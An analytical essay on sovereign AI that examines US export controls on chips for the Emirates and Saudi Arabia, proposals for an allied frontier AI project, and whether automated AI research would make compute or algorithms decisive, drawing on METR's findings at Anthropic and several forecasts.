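The Emirates has the broadest access to American AI chips in the Gulf, but Washington keeps control over that access. Buyers in South Korea, which has long been among Washington's closest export-control partners, generally need no licence for such chips. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same group of partners but kept the licence requirement there, with exceptions for approved buyers such as G42 and its cloud company Core42. Under the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*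 (Federal Register, 2026), the exception for those two companies expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply again if they have not become American by then. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, received the same access in the Emirates with no expiry date.

The rule does not define a US company. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares, and it has held exploratory talks about such a sale. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, expects Abu Dhabi to keep its status without restructuring. If G42 did sell, the Emirates would secure the chips but give up the company that was supposed to make the country an AI power.

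In 2025 Washington approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and the same number to the UAE's G42. The American government can still revoke HUMAIN's licence for a particular product or user. HUMAIN's new agreement with Nvidia includes 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, each more powerful than a GB300, so the full order may need another approval.

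A government that buys foreign chips may not be free to choose who uses them. A shipment to the Emirates is exempt from the licence requirement only if every end user is on the approved list. Government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies and government contractors don't automatically. The Emirates also accepted limits on cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

American cloud companies also have leverage because they run many of the data centres. Amazon planned to open its Saudi cloud region in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). Worldwide, about 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the think tank CNAS have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American clouds mostly comes to depend on another layer of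 American technology instead. A host can also lose service for reasons outside either government's control. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's Emirati data-centre zones, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data held only in one of them.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could also cut off access to finished models. It told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Allied governments and companies lost access without warning. Later that month Washington exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Fable returned to international users on July 1.

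The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it affected decisions abroad. Outlook Business' *Tokens, Talent and Sarvam AI's Big Fight to Build a Frontier LLM* reports that Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion within days, though it says investors had commercial reasons as well. In August, South Korea's vice-minister for science cited export controls as a reason to build a national model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers' growing revenue from foreign customers gives Washington a reason not to issue such orders often, but that it issued this one anyway.

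### Why few states can be independent

Woodward and Rogoyski see rising costs as the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. South Korea's frontier budget and the budget for India's whole AI mission total about $4.6 billion, around a ninth of the cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

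Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year, so a determined state can always build something like last year's model, but it will always remain behind the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a newcomer needs the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how, which it can't simply buy.

In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that no state outside the two leaders in AI can control every layer of the technology, from chipmaking machines to models, however much it spends. Even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. In Späth's view, states can only choose among forms of "managed dependency", by spreading their suppliers and bargaining over terms.

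Woodward and Rogoyski's pessimism is convincing about independence but less so about capability. Their table of national programmes leaves out South Korea, the country that fits their view least well. Korean start-ups have not reached the frontier, but Motif came within a year of it with a few hundred state-supplied chips and any chips of its own, while remaining entirely dependent on Nvidia. The Emirates had far more money than Korea's start-ups but have no comparable model. This fits the history of the steel plants and memory-chip makers, where how much the firms got out of foreign equipment depended on their engineers.

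### The case for an allied project

If the entry price is too high for one state, several could share it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project in which the United States would lead partners such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and private companies would work as contractors. Belfield's model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme in which allies paid towards the F-35 in return for work and early access.

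The partners would first promise to buy the next generation of chips, since companies will already have ordered the current one. They would build a cluster in the United States under American security, train a frontier model on it, and share the model. Users in member countries could use it over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy. If this pilot worked, the partners would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Chipmakers would later sell their best chips to the project before other buyers, and private developers would gradually join it.

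Belfield thinks such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country, and less frightening to rivals, because no partner could secretly use it for a surprise attack. Besides money, allies would bring essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands and East Asia), researchers (Britain and Canada) and cheap electricity (France, Canada and Scandinavia).

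Belfield also describes the weaknesses of an allied project. If all members voted, they could deadlock or outvote the United States, so he expects the American government to make the decisions and consult the others, who could leave. More members would also mean more chances for spies. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had come there with the British. Of his three options, a company project, a national project and an allied project, Belfield ranks the allied project as the least feasible.

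Two developments since 2024 make it harder to win support for Belfield's proposal. A main reason for Washington to back it was to share a cost that Belfield thought might be too large for companies, but the largest American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year between them. For the allies, a cluster on American soil under American control would leave them exposed to an order like the one in June 2026, which at first made no exception for them. Britain lost its place in the American nuclear programme in 1946 after contributing scientists and research. A treaty might protect members better than goodwill protected Britain, though Belfield's version gives them no formal vote.

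America's allies could pool resources without it. Belfield calls this very much second best, mainly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China and could hardly defy Washington over chips. He still thinks threatening to pool without the United States might win allies better terms. The closest existing effort is the European Union's InvestAI programme, which aims to mobilise €200 billion and help set up four or five sites, each with about 100,000 chips bought from abroad. Airbus, the usual European precedent for pooling, took 33 years to overtake Boeing, and its American engine supplier kept delivering.

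### Reaching the frontier or securing access

Governments often use "sovereign AI" for two different aims. One is to have a model as good as the best. The other, which is far cheaper, is to ensure that the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces can keep using good models whatever happens abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models for critical services cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions. They warn that a state producing open models can stop releasing new ones, so governments should keep copies of the weights they have.

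South Korea now funds both aims, through a contest it has steered towards industrial use and a separate frontier programme. HUMAIN and most of India's subsidies serve the second aim. Foreign backing has also served it, by giving Gulf governments and companies computing power they couldn't have built alone, and India more and somewhat cheaper chips. But this access is only as dependable as the supplier's policy. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Despite decades of alliance, the possibility that Washington would deny the signal in a crisis was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

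Foreign backing has done much less for the first aim. No programme has used foreign capital to build a frontier model, and the one that came closest relied on foreign suppliers only for hardware.

The sample has only four programmes, though, and most are under two years old. HUMAIN's large chip deliveries start in mid-2027, and South Korea hasn't bought the chips for its frontier programme. The April deadline will show whether G42 can keep both its chips and its owners. Samsung took nine years to go from deciding to make memory chips to leading the market, so it is too early to call any of these programmes a failure.

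## Whether automated AI research would change the value of backing

Governments that now pay for national AI programmes may not have the nine years that Samsung needed, because AI systems are taking over part of the work of building better AI. In March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

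Automated AI research could make outside backers nearly irrelevant or more powerful than they are now. If better AI speeds up the search for still better AI, a small lead could grow too fast for outside backing to help rivals catch up. But automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Once research labour is plentiful, compute may be the only scarce input, and those who supply it could decide who leads.

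### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe the dispute with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A simple version is

Y = [0.5K^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r)

where Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable, and at very negative values the scarcer one limits output. The race model with the square root, in which money and capacity each mattered equally, is the case r = 0.

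Suppose K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1, and automation then raises L a hundredfold. If r = 0.5, output rises about 30-fold. If r = −1, it doesn't quite double, and even a millionfold increase in labour would not take it past 2.

Suppose a challenger's algorithms are worse than the leader's, so that each of its chips does a tenth as much research labour. Suppose also that a backer gives the challenger three times the leader's compute, some for experiments and some to run AI researchers.

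| Developer | Compute for experiments | Research labour | Output if r = 0.5 | Output if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one before automation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader with better algorithms | 1 | 100 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Challenger with a generous backer | 3 | 30 | 13 | 5.5 |

If labour can replace compute, the leader does more than twice as much research as the challenger despite having a third of the chips, but if it can't, the challenger does almost three times as much. Chips are useful in both cases because automated researchers run on them, and tripling all of a developer's compute triples its output whatever r is. The value of r determines whether better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips.

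### What the spending of four companies shows

The main attempt to estimate from real data how easily compute can replace researchers is Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They then looked at what companies do when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. A company that responds by switching heavily to compute can evidently replace researchers with it.

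Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). When σ is above 1, labour and compute replace each other easily, and when it is below 1, each needs the other. The two cases in the table have σ = 2 and σ = 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute as the input. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 35-fold in the formula above. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments rises with it.

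The estimates disagree because a unit of compute became much cheaper while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Companies put a growing share of their spending into compute as its price fell relative to wages, which makes compute look like a good replacement for people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by that cost, companies spent a larger share on compute as it became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

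Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%.

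The 2.58 estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but the two values are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold at which the prospects for runaway progress change in their model.

Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls their findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether small experiments show what will work in a huge model. If they do, clever researchers can save a great deal of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that targeted experiments would teach more than further analysis of such weak data. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own.

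### The case for a loop in software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI progress could keep accelerating even if nobody built another chip. AI systems that can do all AI research would find better algorithms. These would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately.

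Good ideas get harder to find, which is an obvious obstacle to the loop. Whether the loop overcomes it depends on the returns to research, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time researchers double their total effort. After full automation, doubling efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Assuming no loss from having many researchers work in parallel, returns of 1.5 mean that each doubling of efficiency takes 21% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes an eighth as long as the first. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about 14 times as long as the first.

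Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, cite central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A seven-month lag would then amount to almost six years of progress at today's pace. A new backer could hardly offer enough to matter at that point, though it might have decided the race by helping a developer start the loop a few months earlier.

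In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that if AI research becomes fully automated, there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance that it would fit more than ten years into that time at about 20%. These odds rest partly on their judgement about how much software can still improve.

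The most serious objection is that a lack of compute could hold back automated research. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have always reduced the compute an experiment needs, so experiments could keep speeding up on the same chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, better algorithms make experiments and the frontier model equally more efficient, so a company can still run only the same number of frontier-sized experiments. Eth and Davidson's reply therefore works only if small experiments are informative enough.

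Work that AI can't do may also slow the loop. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, progress could be at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem by separating improvements that let each chip do more research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do, but it leaves out limits on compute. Training runs, which can take three months or more, are another obstacle, though developers can keep improving a model after its main training.

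The loop must also end, because no algorithm can improve forever. A follower with similar chips would then approach the same limit some months after the leader, and compute would again separate them. The leader might still use those months to make its position permanent. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% a point multiplies productivity by 3.3 a year, while 15% would multiply it by seven. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

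They also describe a slower loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which train better models. A developer for which this works can replace its backers' money with revenue from customers, as Anthropic has begun to do. A challenger with little revenue would need a backer even more.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In November, the research nonprofit METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

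It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and said the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

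Even a doubling is evidence about r. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms. If the half from compute didn't speed up, the algorithmic half must have gone about three times as fast for total progress to double. Counting only the part that METR credits to AI, software progress went about 2.6 times as fast. That is above the ceiling of 2 that the formula sets when r = −1, which favours the view that labour can replace compute.

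This doesn't settle the matter, because the figure is only about 1.5 at the low end of METR's range. The ceiling also depends on the formula's equal weights, and Anthropic had more chips for experiments at the end of the year than at the start.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, know-how from a leading laboratory could still be very valuable to a challenger.

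### Forecasts that changed within weeks

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as being reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

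Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several simply extend recent trends. Three months earlier, the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. At the end of 2025 the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is reasonable, but such large changes mean the 2027 date could easily move again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

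In the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), a government can change the leader's share of compute. In one of its two endings, the American president makes trailing companies sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. China stays in the race by stealing the leader's model. Lifland and colleagues now think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if an American company built one soon. The theft would give a challenger the leader's algorithms but not its chips, so it would most help one that already had plenty of compute.

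Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly. If they are right, a few months' lead in the laboratory is worth less, because hospitals, banks and governments can't use new models that fast. Backers that bring customers and the trust of regulators would then matter more, and a lab that is behind would have time to catch up.

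They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so the two results are compatible.

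### Observations that would separate the two views

Some of the evidence could arrive within a year or two:

| What to watch | If a head start feeds on itself | If compute decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research budgets, as AI researchers get cheaper | A growing share goes to running AI researchers | A growing share goes to experiments |
| Small experiments | They predict what works in the largest models | They often mislead |
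| Lags between developers | They lengthen even when the ratio of compute is steady | They follow the ratio of compute |
| Developers with many chips but weaker models, such as SpaceXAI | They keep trailing | They climb as AI researchers become available to everyone |

The last test could mislead, because leading companies may keep their best AI researchers to themselves. A lagging company would then be short of labour as well as algorithms, and its failure to catch up would be weak evidence about compute. If AI agents keep failing at open-ended research while their benchmark scores rise, that would be evidence against both columns and for the view of Kapoor and his co-authors.

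AI companies' research budgets would be the most direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these.
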